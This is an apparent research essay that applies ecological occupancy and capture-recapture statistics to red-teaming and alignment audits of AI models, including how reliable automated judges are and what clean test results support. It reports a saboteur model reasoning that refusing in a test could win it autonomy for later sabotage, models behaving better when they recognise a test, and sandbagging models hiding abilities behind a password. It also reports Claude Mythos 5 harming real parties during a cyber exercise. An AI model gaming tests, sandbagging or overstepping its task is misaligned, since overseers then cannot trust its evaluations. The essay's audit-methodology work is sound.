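Natural failures found in some other way could provide a check. Suppose users report 20 different failures in a released model, and the audit before release had found eight of them. The audit's detection rate for failures of this kind is then about 40%, by the same reasoning that Petersen and Lincoln applied to marked animals. This estimate would be too high for the remaining failures if the ones users notice are also the easiest for auditors to find.

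### When a model recognizes the test

A model may behave better when it recognizes that someone is testing it. Suppose it recognizes a test with probability *r*, and let *p*₀ be the detection probability when it doesn't recognize the test and *p*₁ the detection probability when it does. The overall detection probability is

*p* = (1 − *r*)*p*₀ + *r**p*₁.

If the positive control never recognizes a test and has a *p* of 0.6, four audits have a 97% chance of finding its failure. A model with the same failure that recognizes 80% of tests, and never shows the failure in those, has a *p* of 0.12, so four audits have only a 40% chance of finding it. An auditor who used the control's detection rate would underestimate ψ by a factor of five. Kaur also argues that test recognition makes a control's detection rate too high for the real target.

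In a simulated conversation, an employee demanded that one of Treutlein and colleagues' saboteurs deploy another AI model without authorization. Before refusing, the saboteur wrote in its private reasoning that its goal was sabotage and that, if this was a test, refusing might get it more autonomy for later sabotage. The auditors could see the goal only because the model wrote it down. Treutlein and colleagues didn't test saboteurs that reliably recognize audits, and they list this as a limitation.

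Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns an exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and its usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs, it went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of the test.

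In an occupancy model, better training could lower ψ, but test awareness would lower only *p*. Suppose a newer model has the same tendency as Mythos 5, which misbehaved in 21% of runs, but recognizes the test in 95% of runs and behaves well in those. It would have a 64% chance of completing 43 runs without misbehaving. That result would look like an improvement even if the model behaved no better outside the test.

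Animals that learn to avoid traps after being caught once cause a related problem in capture–recapture studies. Biologists recapture fewer marked animals and conclude that the population is larger than it is. The same thing would happen in an occupancy study. Suppose 60 of 100 sites are occupied and the first survey detects the species at 30 of them. If detection then falls to 25% at those 30 sites but stays at 50% at the other 30 occupied sites, the two surveys will suggest that 90 sites are occupied.

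A language model with fixed weights and no memory of earlier conversations can't learn from one survey to the next. If it avoids tests, it learned to do so during training, before the first survey. This makes the estimate too low, whereas animals that learn to avoid traps after being caught make it too high. Suppose 60 of 100 request types are vulnerable, but the model always recognizes tests on 30 of them and never fails those tests. With a *p* of 0.5 on the other 30, the estimate is 30 vulnerable types, half the true number. This error is also harder to notice, because the model doesn't show the drop in detection after the first capture that biologists can look for in animals.

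Red teams can look for test recognition by making some tests more realistic than others and adding realism to the equation for *p*. Anthropic has developed a measure of how easy it is to tell Petri's transcripts from real use, and has studied whether giving the auditor resources from real deployments makes its tests more realistic. If detection rises with realism, test recognition is a likely cause, although realistic tests may also give a model more opportunities to misbehave. But if the model recognizes even the most realistic tests, the red team has no data from unrecognized ones and would have to extrapolate.

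METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, has raised this concern about Anthropic's own audits. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which dealt with Claude Opus 4.6, asked for a deeper investigation of test recognition. METR disagreed with Anthropic mainly about the alignment assessment's sensitivity, which corresponds to *p*. The assessment had missed some minor misbehaviour, and METR thought that test recognition might have weakened it further.

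Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, partly because Anthropic's alignment assessment found none. It also lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

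The published detection rates don't remove this doubt. A convincing positive control would have a serious hidden failure and behave well whenever it recognized a test. The models in the sandbagging game come closest, because they were trained to hide their abilities unless the prompt contained a password. The auditors also did worst in that game.

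## False detections and unreliable judges

The basic occupancy model treats a single success as proof that a request type is vulnerable. But a red team usually relies on a judge to identify successes, and a judge can flag a harmless response. The campaign then records a false detection, meaning a failure at a site that lacks it. False detections raise the estimate of ψ, and running more campaigns raises it further.

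### Small error rates add up

Suppose each campaign against a safe request type has a 2% chance of a false detection. If these errors are independent, the chance of at least one false detection in *K* campaigns is 1 − 0.98^*K*, which is 7.8% for 4 campaigns and 33% for 20.

The table shows what the basic model would estimate in a large sample if each campaign also had a 29% chance of breaking a vulnerable type.

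| | 4 campaigns per type | 20 campaigns per type |
|---|---|---|
| Safe types with at least one false detection | 7.8% | 33% |
| Estimated ψ when 51% of types are vulnerable | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Estimated ψ when 5% of types are vulnerable | 0.27 | 0.48 |

The error is largest for rare failures, because most types are then safe and any detection on them is false. If 5 of 100 types are vulnerable, four campaigns per type should record a success on about 11 types, about 7 of which are actually safe. False detections also rarely repeat on the same type, so the basic model underestimates *p* and corrects for missed failures that don't exist.

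In *Generalized Site Occupancy Models Allowing for False Positive and False Negative Errors*, Royle and Link (2006) found the same bias in simulations with five visits per site, a detection probability of 0.4 and a true ψ of 0.6. The basic estimate of ψ averaged 0.72 when each visit had a 5% chance of a false detection, and 0.82 when the chance was 10%.

### How often judges are wrong

A 2% chance per campaign may be optimistic. When Wan and colleagues compared eight automated judges, one of the researchers labelled all 1,040 responses to the GCG attack by hand and counted 48 successes. The table uses the paper's counts for four of the judges. The last column assumes that a judge's errors are independent.

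| Judge | Harmful responses flagged | Harmless responses flagged | Share of flags that were right | Chance of a false flag in 100 harmless responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 85% | 2.7% | 60% | 94% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 94% | 2.0% | 69% | 87% |
| HarmBench classifier | 56% | 0.6% | 82% | 45% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 27% | 4.5% | 22% | 99% |

If a campaign contains 100 prompts and the judge screens every reply, even the most cautious of these judges could have a false-detection rate far above 2% per campaign. In practice, errors cluster, which lowers the figures in the last column. For example, OpenAI Moderation wrongly flagged 34 responses from Llama 3, and 32 of them were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons. However, a judge like this could flag the same type of request in campaign after campaign even though the model handles it safely, making it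 look like a failure that is easy to find.

Some of these disagreements come from different definitions of harm rather than from errors. One model answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates, which two judges flagged as violent and two others accepted as parody. These judges were measuring different values of ψ. The cutoff on a scoring scale also changes the measured rate. When Wan and colleagues counted scores of 3 or more out of 5 as successes, one judge's rate was 4.6%, and when they counted only scores of 5, it was 1.3%. A red team has to define the failure before it can say how often its judge is wrong. The hand labels come from one person, so they are only a reference point.

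Translated requests produced a much larger disagreement between judges. Nguyen and colleagues translated 50 harmful requests into Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani, sent them to three models, and translated the replies back. A search for refusal phrases gave a success rate of 96.0%, while a Qwen3 model following written criteria gave 2.7%. Translation ranked first of eight attacks under the refusal search and last under the Qwen3 judge. The researchers read 50 of the replies from one model, Vicuna, and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, which isn't a refusal but doesn't help an attacker. They didn't check the Qwen3 judge against human labels, so the true rate may differ from 2.7%, but the refusal search clearly counted many useless replies as successes.

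Even a judge that catches most real successes can produce mostly false flags when successes are rare. Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, describe a red-teaming tool that reported many jailbreaks, most of which turned out to be refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. They explain this with a calculation. Suppose that 5% of attempts really succeed, and that the judge flags 90% of the successes and 30% of the failures. Out of 1,000 attempts, it flags 45 real successes and 285 failures, so only 14% of its flags are right. In general,

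share of flags that are right = π × Se / [π × Se + (1 − π)(1 − Sp)],

where π is the share of attempts that succeed, Se (sensitivity) is the share of successes that the judge flags, and Sp (specificity) is the share of failures that it correctly leaves alone.

The 30% false-flag rate is a rough estimate for simple pattern-matching judges. In the data from Wan and colleagues, about 5% of responses were also harmful, but the refusal search flagged only 2.7% of the harmless ones, and 60% of its flags were correct. The difference between 14% and 60% comes almost entirely from the false-flag rate, so a red team should measure that rate on its own responses.

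Noumi and colleagues also found that some tools record an attack as a failure when the judge couldn't evaluate the reply, for example because the provider blocked it. An occupancy model can treat such an attempt as a missing survey, which is better than counting it as a failure, but some bias will remain if providers mostly block replies to attacks that were working.

### A likelihood with two kinds of error

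Royle and Link extend the basic model by letting surveys succeed at unaffected sites as well. A survey records the failure with probability *p*₁₁ at a site that has it and *p*₁₀ at a site that lacks it. The probability of a particular history with *y* successes in *K* surveys is then

ψ × *p*₁₁^*y* × (1 − *p*₁₁)^(*K* − *y*) + (1 − ψ) × *p*₁₀^*y* × (1 − *p*₁₀)^(*K* − *y*).

The likelihood is the product of this expression over all sites. If *p*₁₀ is zero, the second term is zero for any site with a success and 1 − ψ for any site without one, so the model reduces to the basic one. The red team needs at least three surveys per site because there are three parameters to estimate.

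When false detections are possible, a single success doesn't prove that a type is vulnerable. Dividing the first term by the whole sum gives the chance that it is. Suppose that 5% of types are vulnerable, *p*₁₁ is 0.29 and *p*₁₀ is 0.02. A type with one success in four campaigns then has only a 22% chance of being vulnerable, and a type with two successes has an 85% chance. If 51% of types are vulnerable, these chances rise to 85% and 99%.

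The likelihood always has two equally good solutions, because swapping *p*₁₁ with *p*₁₀ and ψ with 1 − ψ leaves it unchanged. In Royle and Link's example, the species occupies 80% of sites, and surveys record it 70% of the time where it is present and 40% of the time where it is absent. The data would be just as probable if it occupied 20% of sites, and surveys recorded it 40% of the time where it was present and 70% of the time where it was absent. Royle and Link choose between the two by requiring *p*₁₁ to be greater than *p*₁₀. This is a reasonable assumption for a red team, since a procedure that reported failures more often where there were none would be useless. But it can't be inferred from the data, and the estimates become unstable when the two probabilities are close.

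Allowing for false detections can change an estimate a lot. When Royle and Link refitted some of the bird records from the roadside survey described earlier, the estimate of ψ fell from 0.52 to 0.41 for song sparrows and from 0.72 to 0.36 for common yellowthroats. Both new estimates are below the share of stops where observers had recorded the bird, which can't happen in the basic model. For song sparrows, the false-detection rate was only 1.9% per visit, but over 11 visits that is enough to produce at least one false record at 19% of empty stops.

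However, Royle and Link doubt their own result for ovenbirds. The new model cut the estimated share of occupied stops from 0.84 to about 0.43, with a detection probability of 0.83 at occupied stops and a false-detection rate of 0.17 at the others. But ovenbirds have a distinctive call that a trained observer is unlikely to get wrong. They may instead live at nearly every stop and be much harder to hear at some of them. Both explanations give the same likelihood, so no analysis of these records can show which is right.

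The worked example with 100 request types has the same ambiguity. If we assume a false-detection rate of 2%, the best-fitting values are about 0.43 for ψ (down from 0.51) and 0.32 for *p*₁₁. With these values, the model predicts that 62.0 types are never broken, 21.6 are broken once, 12.2 twice and 3.7 three times, which fits the data almost as well as the basic model. But the same predictions follow if every type is vulnerable and a campaign breaks 43 of them 32% of the time and the other 57 2% of the time. In that case, the 2% is the attackers' success rate on the harder types instead of the judge's error rate, and ψ is 1 instead of 0.43.

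### Having people confirm some of the flags

More information about individual detections can resolve this. Miller, Nichols and colleagues (2011), in *Improving occupancy estimation when two types of observational error occur*, divide detections into certain ones, which can only happen where the species is present, and uncertain ones, which may be false. Seeing an animal might be certain, for example, and finding tracks uncertain. If *b* is the probability that a detection at an occupied site is certain, each survey has these possible results:

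| | No detection | Uncertain detection | Certain detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species absent | 1 − *p*₁₀ | *p*₁₀ | 0 |
| Species present | 1 − *p*₁₁ | (1 − *b*)*p*₁₁ | *b**p*₁₁ |

An uncertain detection followed by a survey with no detection has probability

ψ(1 − *b*)*p*₁₁(1 − *p*₁₁) + (1 − ψ)*p*₁₀(1 − *p*₁₀).

If the detection is certain, the second term is zero and the first becomes ψ*b**p*₁₁(1 − *p*₁₁). Detections that are certain show that some sites are occupied, which removes the mirror-image solution. A related version of the model uses two survey methods, one of which never makes false detections. Surveyors need at least three visits in total, and they can use the method without false detections at only some sites, as long as those sites are representative.

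Miller and colleagues tested both versions in an experiment that simulated surveys with broadcast recordings of southern leopard frogs, so they knew which sites were "occupied". The basic model overestimated occupancy by nearly 80%. Both new versions were highly accurate when the researchers classified a small portion of the true detections as certain.

They also simulated 324 combinations of parameters. The new versions helped most when occupancy was low, detection was poor and there were many surveys. Surveying more sites did little to reduce the basic model's bias. Keeping the uncertain detections worked better than discarding them all and fitting the basic model to the rest, since even an unreliable detection provides some information.

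In surveys at 124 sites in Maryland, Miller and colleagues treated faint frog choruses as uncertain detections, and louder choruses and frogs found in ponds as certain ones. For pickerel frogs, allowing for false detections cut the estimated occupancy by more than half. Yet the model that allowed for them fitted the data only slightly better than the one that didn't, so an analyst who chose between the models by fit alone could easily have picked the higher estimate.

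A red team can have people review a random sample of the responses that the judge flagged. Confirmed responses become certain detections, and unreviewed flags stay uncertain. Rejected flags are worth recording separately because they show how often the judge's flags are wrong. *Modeling false positive detections in species occurrence data under different study designs* (Chambert, Miller and Nichols, 2015) extends the approach to three common ways of collecting such extra information.

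Red teams have an advantage over most frog surveys because they can save every transcript and reread it. In the worked example, only 59 campaigns succeeded, so a person could review all of them. The 21 types with a single success are the most informative. If the judge has a 2% error rate per campaign, a reviewer should reject about four of the 21. If the system is instead vulnerable on every type but hard to break on some, the reviewer should confirm all 21. When an automated attacker produces thousands of flags, reviewers have to check a sample.

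Reviewing detections only works if the reviewers are right. Wan and colleagues note that an annotator with programming experience can tell whether code would work, but may find an invented claim about an unfamiliar country plausible. Miller and colleagues suggest relaxing their model by replacing its "certain" category with a "less uncertain" one, whose false-detection rate is lower but not zero.

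Reviewing flags also doesn't reveal harmful responses that the judge missed. If the judge misses them at random, the misses only lower *p*₁₁. But the HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 successful attacks on Llama 3, and 14 of those 16 produced misinformation such as fake reviews. A red team relying on it could conclude that the model doesn't produce misinformation. To find these misses, reviewers need to read some of the responses the judge didn't flag. In *Performance of species occurrence estimators*, Miller, Bailey and colleagues (2015) likewise found that unequal detectability and misidentification can both cause severe errors, and they recommend modelling the two together.

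### Correcting for known error rates

Medical researchers have a simpler correction for tests with known error rates. If a judge with sensitivity Se and specificity Sp flags a share *q* of responses, then

*q* = π × Se + (1 − π)(1 − Sp),

where π is now the true share of harmful responses. Solving for π gives the estimator from Rogan and Gladen's *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978):

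π = (*q* + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

In the calculation by Noumi and colleagues, the judge flagged 33% of attempts, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. The formula gives (0.33 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.05, which matches the true rate of 5%. But the estimate depends heavily on the specificity. If the red team had measured the specificity as 0.68, it would have estimated a rate of 1.7%, and if it had measured 0.72, it would have estimated 8.1%.

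*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this estimator, with the judge's error rates measured on a human-labelled sample. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies it to a GPT-5.4 judge with a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. With these values, the correction leaves a raw rate of 20% almost unchanged but lowers a raw rate of 5% to about 2%.

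The correction can also fail completely. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), three of four corrected rates for one dataset were below zero, because the estimate of specificity came from only three labels. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge flagged nothing in a batch where people had confirmed 23 defects. When *q* is zero, the formula can't produce a positive estimate.

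*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that a judge's error rates measured on one model may not apply to another. The HarmBench classifier caught 17 of 22 successful attacks against Llama 2 but only 10 of 26 against Llama 3. Based on hand labels, the true success rates were 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3, while the classifier's raw rates were 4.4% and 1.9%. Applying the formula with the classifier's average error rates changes the raw rates to 6.9% and 2.4%. The correction makes the Llama 2 estimate less accurate, and Llama 3 still looks much safer than it is.

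Even a perfect correction gives only the share of responses that are harmful, which mixes presence with detection. To estimate ψ, the red team can apply the same formula to whole campaigns:

ψ = (share of types broken − *p*₁₀) / (*p*₁₁ − *p*₁₀).

A positive control gives *p*₁₁, and a model known to lack the failure gives *p*₁₀. In the earlier positive-control example, 20 of 100 types broke and *p* was 0.4, so the estimate of ψ was 0.5. If the same procedure also produces false detections in 5% of campaigns against a model without the failure, the estimate falls to 0.15/0.35, or 0.43.

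### Two judges and no reference labels

Sometimes nobody knows the error rates. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed how to estimate them by applying two tests to the same people in two populations with different rates of disease. For judges, the populations could be responses to plain requests and responses to jailbreaks. In population *g*, with a harmful share π_*g*, the probability that both judges flag a response is

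π_*g* × Se₁ × Se₂ + (1 − π_*g*)(1 − Sp₁)(1 − Sp₂),

and the probability that only judge 1 flags it is

π_*g* × Se₁ × (1 − Se₂) + (1 − π_*g*)(1 − Sp₁) × Sp₂.

The two populations each provide three independent proportions, and these six are exactly enough to estimate the harmful share in each population and the sensitivity and specificity of each test. As in Royle and Link's model, there is also a mirror-image solution, which the analyst rules out by assuming that the tests are better than chance.

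Hui and Walter used two skin tests for tuberculosis, given to 555 people in a school district and 1,322 in a study at a sanatorium. They estimated that 2.7% of the school district group and 71.7% of the sanatorium group had the disease, and that the two tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of cases. These miss rates are close to the 3.0% and 3.3% found in a separate study of 362 patients with laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis.

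The method assumes that each test has the same error rates in both populations and that the two tests err independently given the true state. Hui and Walter considered independence reasonable for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test. It is less plausible for two language models reading the same text, because they are much more alike.

Shared errors can badly distort the method's estimates. Suppose 5% of responses are harmful in one population and 40% in the other. Suppose also that both judges have a sensitivity of 0.9 and wrongly flag the same 10% of harmless responses. Because the judges never disagree about a harmless response, their false flags look like real successes. The best-fitting specificity is 100%, and the estimated harmful shares are about 15% and 46%.

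Current language models do share errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested judges on choosing the better of two responses. Ten small open models and prompt variants provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from different companies were right 91% to 93% of the time, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. On a dataset about safety, the same three were right only 71% of the time and provided as much information as 1.4 independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent.

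A second judge also improves precision less when it shares the first judge's errors. In an example from Noumi and colleagues, a second judge with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.9 checks the 330 flagged attempts. If its errors are independent of the first judge's, about 67 flags remain and 57% of them are correct, up from 14%, but if it repeats all of the first judge's mistakes, the figure stays at 14%. Noumi and colleagues recommend a second judge that differs meaningfully from the first, such as a model from another provider. Results from Hossain and colleagues suggest that changing the provider may not be enough, because errors were about as correlated between companies as within one. Combining leading models with small open ones worked better, since the two groups shared few errors.

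Asking the same judge several times helps even less. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* fits a model mathematically identical to Royle and Link's to ten ratings per item. On the easier of its two datasets, ten ratings carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. The model's 95% intervals for the false acceptance rate missed the true value in all 42 settings, because the model treats the judge's consistency as evidence of accuracy. With a beta-binomial version that allows for correlated ratings, about 90% of the intervals on the easier dataset contained the true value.

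*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) explains that judges' verdicts alone can only give a range for the true rate unless we assume something about how the judges' errors are related. A few human labels narrow that range considerably. When the researchers who studied repeated ratings revealed the true answer for 10% of items, the average error in estimated prevalence fell from 12.2 to 2.7 percentage points in settings where the judge was better than chance. They chose the labelled items to match the true mix of right and wrong answers, so a random sample of the same size would probably help somewhat less.

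## What a run of zero detections supports

A red team looking for a rare, severe failure may run campaigns against every type of request and never find it. The occupancy model isn't enough to interpret this result, because it estimates the detection probability *p* from repeat successes and here there are none. To calculate how likely it is that the failure is absent, the red team needs outside estimates of how likely the failure was before testing and how often a campaign would find it if it existed.

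### Many values of ψ and *p* fit equally well

Suppose that *N* types of request each survive *K* campaigns. The likelihood of the basic model then reduces to

*L*(ψ, *p*) = (1 − ψθ)^*N*, where θ = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*.

The likelihood of zero detections reaches its maximum of one whenever ψ or *p* is zero. A system with no vulnerable types therefore fits the data perfectly, and so does a system in which every type is vulnerable but this red team's campaigns never succeed. Running more campaigns that detect nothing doesn't help distinguish between these two possibilities.

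Less extreme values are also hard to tell apart. If a red team runs four campaigns against each of 100 types, all 400 campaigns will fail with probability 47% when ψ is 0.01 and *p* is 0.29, and with probability 67% when every type is vulnerable and *p* is 0.001. Zero detections are therefore slightly better evidence for the case where every type is vulnerable.

The data do limit the product ψθ. If it were above about 3%, the red team would have broken at least one of the 100 types more than 95% of the time. How much this says about ψ depends on *p*:

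| If *p* is | Chance that four campaigns break a vulnerable type | Largest ψ consistent with no successes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.29 | 74% | 4% |
| 0.05 | 19% | 16% |
| 0.01 | 4% | 75% |
| 0.001 | 0.4% | 100% |

Biologists who count birds and bats killed by wind turbines also miss some of them. *Estimating wind turbine caused bird and bat fatality* warns that finding no carcasses gives little assurance if the search detects only a small proportion of them. A carcass may fall outside the searched area, a scavenger may take it, or the searcher may overlook it. Monitoring programmes therefore commonly run separate experiments to estimate the chance of finding a carcass. A red team can use a positive control to estimate its chance of finding a vulnerability.

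A red team without a positive control might try to express its ignorance as a flat prior, which treats every value between zero and one as equally likely. With a flat prior on ψ, the average ψ starts at 50%, and after the 400 clean campaigns it falls to 1.3% if the red team knows that *p* is 0.29, but only to 47% if it knows that *p* is 0.001. If the red team puts a flat prior on *p* as well, the average ψ falls to 12%. But a flat prior on *p* isn't neutral about rare failures, because it gives only a 1% chance that *p* is below 0.01.

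*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* points out that different supposedly uninformative priors can give conflicting estimates of the rate of an event that has never been observed. It recommends a prior that represents what the analyst knows. For example, after 520 prompts with no harmful response, a flat prior gives an expected failure rate of 0.19%, while the Jeffreys prior, another common default, gives 0.10%. The choice of prior would hardly matter if the data contained thousands of failures.

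### How many clean campaigns are enough

For one type of request, the formula for the chance of presence after no detections is easier to use in terms of odds:

odds of presence afterwards = odds beforehand × (1 − *p*)^*K*.

A 50% chance is odds of 1, and a 5% chance is odds of 1/19. To get from 50% to below 5%, the red team needs enough clean campaigns to make (1 − *p*)^*K* smaller than 1/19. If *p* is 0.3, eight clean campaigns lower the chance to about 5.5% and nine lower it to 3.9%, so the team needs nine. If *p* is 0.05, the team needs 58.

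| *p* | Starting from 10% | Starting from 50% | Starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 9 | 15 |
| 0.1 | 8 | 28 | 49 |
| 0.05 | 15 | 58 | 101 |
| 0.01 | 75 | 293 | 512 |

Ecologists do similar calculations. *Inferring the absence of a species* (2002) uses five years of data on three European snake species to calculate how many unsuccessful visits to a site justify assuming that a species is absent. The calculation requires knowing the probability of detecting the species on each visit, which may change with the habitat, the season, the observer and the size of the snake population. *Inferring pathogen presence when sample misclassification and partial observation*, a study of a fungus that infects bats, found that the number of samples needed for 95% certainty of absence was very sensitive to prior information.

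An error in *p* can greatly change the conclusion. Suppose a red team believes that *p* is 0.3, runs nine campaigns without finding the failure, and reports a 3.9% chance that it is present. If *p* is really 0.1, the chance is 28%, and if *p* is 0.05, the chance is 39%. The red team can't detect the mistake from these results, because it would expect the same results if the failure were absent.

A small positive control leaves a lot of room for such errors. If three of ten campaigns find the failure in a control, the estimate of *p* is 0.3, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.07 to 0.65. The number of clean campaigns needed could then be anywhere from 3 to 43.

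Getting the average *p* right isn't enough either. Suppose *p* is 0.55 for half of the ways the failure could be hidden and 0.05 for the other half. The average is still 0.3, but nine clean campaigns now leave a 24% chance that the failure is present, and the red team needs 44 to get below 5%. The first few campaigns mostly rule out the possibility that the failure is easy to find. After that, each clean campaign provides about as much evidence as it would if *p* were 0.05.

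If nine campaigns against each of 100 types all fail, applying the 3.9% to each type separately suggests that about four are vulnerable. But if half of the types had been vulnerable with a *p* of 0.3, the red team should have broken about 48 types. Either the starting estimate of 50% was far too high, which would be reassuring, or *p* is far below 0.3, which would mean the test was too weak to support any conclusion. The campaigns can't show which explanation is right.

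### What the rule of three bounds

The rule of three needs neither a prior nor a value for *p*. If each attempt has a chance *r* of producing the failure, *n* independent attempts will all be clean with probability (1 − *r*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *r* gives a 95% upper bound:

*r* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

If a model has no failures on 520 prompts, the size of the AdvBench test set, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.57%, or about one in 174. With no failures on 2,100 prompts, the bound is 0.14%. Kaur recommends that laboratories report these bounds, since they already have the data.

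The bound applies to the failure rate under the tested prompts, which in an occupancy model is the product ψ*p. It isn't a probability that the failure is absent. After nine clean campaigns against one type, the bound on the success rate per campaign is 28%, so the true rate could still be 5%, or zero. The 3.9% chance that the failure is present, calculated from the same nine campaigns, depends on the extra assumptions that the success rate is either 0.3 or zero and that both were equally likely at the start.

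An upper bound is also a poor substitute for an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using 95% bounds to be conservative can backfire in later decisions. Suppose a developer finds no failures in 100 prompts about one topic and 10 failures in 1,000 prompts about another. The upper bounds are about 3% and 1.7%, so a developer who ranks topics by their upper bounds would work on the first topic before the second, even though only the second has any observed failures.

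### Counting tasks instead of runs

The rule of three assumes independent attempts, and a record with no detections often contains fewer independent attempts than it seems to. Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, analysed 456 recorded runs, four on each of 114 tasks, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acted as a customer service agent for a phone company. One of the company's rules allowed the agent at most one tool call per message, and the agent never broke it.

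Treating all 456 runs as independent gives an upper bound of 0.66% on the rate of violations. Huang calls this figure optimistic because runs of the same task are related, and counts the 114 tasks instead, which gives a bound of 2.6%. The lower bound assumes no correlation between runs of the same task, and the higher one assumes that all four runs always give the same result. The true correlation is probably somewhere between these extremes, but it can't be estimated from a record with no violations.

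Both bounds concern one precisely worded rule. Another rule required the agent to check a customer's data usage before selling more data, and the agent followed it in all 181 runs where it applied. In one of those runs, the agent checked twice, told the customer there was plenty of data left, and then sold a top-up anyway. A zero count for a narrowly defined failure doesn't rule out the broader problem the definition was meant to capture. Huang also applied several other checks to the 456 runs, and 49 runs passed all of them. Huang doesn't count these runs as evidence of compliance, since each check detects only the failures it was designed to find.

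### How far a clean result should shift belief

The rule of three doesn't say how much safer a model should seem after a clean test. Kaur answers this by comparing two hypotheses, that the model's risk is elevated and that it is acceptable. If one trial elicits harm with probability *q*₁ under the first hypothesis and *q*₀ under the second, the likelihood ratio of a clean result in *n* independent trials is

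Λ₀ = [(1 − *q*₁) / (1 − *q*₀)]^*n*.

Multiplying the odds of elevated risk by Λ₀ gives the new odds. A value near one means that the test provided almost no evidence.

A clean result is stronger evidence about common failures than about rare ones. For a fixed set of prompts, *q*₁ and *q*₀ are the harm rates per prompt. Kaur's main examples set the acceptable rate at half the elevated rate. With 520 prompts and an elevated rate of 1%, Λ₀ is about 0.07, so a clean result lowers a 50% chance of elevated risk to about 7%. With an elevated rate of 0.1%, Λ₀ is 0.77, and the chance falls only to 44%.

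This table gives the number of prompts that Kaur calculates for different standards of evidence:

| What a clean result should achieve | Elevated rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds of elevated risk | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Have less than a 5% chance of occurring at the elevated rate | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Divide the odds by 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
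| Divide the odds by 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

Each tenfold fall in the rate requires about ten times as many prompts. Three of the rows compare the elevated rate with half that rate. Comparing the elevated rate with zero would take about half as many prompts.

The amount of evidence a developer needs depends on how harmful each kind of mistake would be. In Kaur's decision rule, if deploying an unsafe model is *L* times as bad as an unnecessary delay, the developer should deploy only when the odds of elevated risk are at most 1/*L*. The 5% target used above corresponds to *L* = 19. If *L* is 100 and the initial probability of elevated risk is 50%, the number of clean campaigns needed rises from 9 to 13 when *p* is 0.3, and from 58 to 90 when *p* is 0.05.

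Kaur then applied these calculations to eight existing test suites, the largest of which has 2,100 prompts. On each of seven of these suites, a model with a true harm rate of 1% would have less than a 5% chance of finishing without a failure. At a rate of 0.1%, that chance would be at least 5% on all eight, including 59.4% on AdvBench and 73.1% on StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts.

Comparing two models is harder. A test needs about 3,679 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between harm rates of 0.5% and 1%. The eight suites' chances of detecting it range from 14.9% to 59.3%.

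The audit uses only one fact about each suite, its size, so it doesn't rank the suites by quality. Kaur assumed the harm rates, and not all the suites measure harm. The 250 prompts from XSTest, for example, are safe requests that test whether a model refuses too often. A developer can still use a suite's size to calculate, before testing, what a clean result would support.

Kaur also compares a clean result with a single harmful response, and finds that with 520 prompts and an elevated rate of 1%, the clean result provides 1.4 times as much evidence. Even a single harmful response favours the acceptable rate of 0.5% here, because about five would be expected at the elevated rate and between two and three at the acceptable rate. When the elevated rate is 0.1%, a single harmful response points to elevated risk and provides 1.7 times as much evidence as a clean result.

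### Why the success rate against safe models matters

The same formula applies to red-team campaigns. If a campaign elicits harm from 90% of risky models and 10% of acceptable ones, Λ₀ for a single clean campaign is 1/9, which lowers a 50% chance of elevated risk to 10%. Kaur calculates that if the elevated rate were 0.1% per prompt, a fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean responses to provide as much evidence.

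If the campaign succeeds against 90% of risky models and 85% of acceptable ones, five clean campaigns provide less evidence than one clean campaign of the first kind. If both rates are 90%, a clean result provides no evidence. An attack success rate against risky models gives *q*₁ but not *q*₀, so a high rate doesn't show that a failed attack is informative.

In an occupancy model for one type of request, *q*₁ is the detection probability and *q*₀ is the false-detection rate. The count of nine campaigns is correct if *q*₀ is zero. It stays at nine if *q*₀ is 2% and rises to 12 if *q*₀ is 10%. False detections therefore affect the interpretation of a clean record much less than an error in *p* does.

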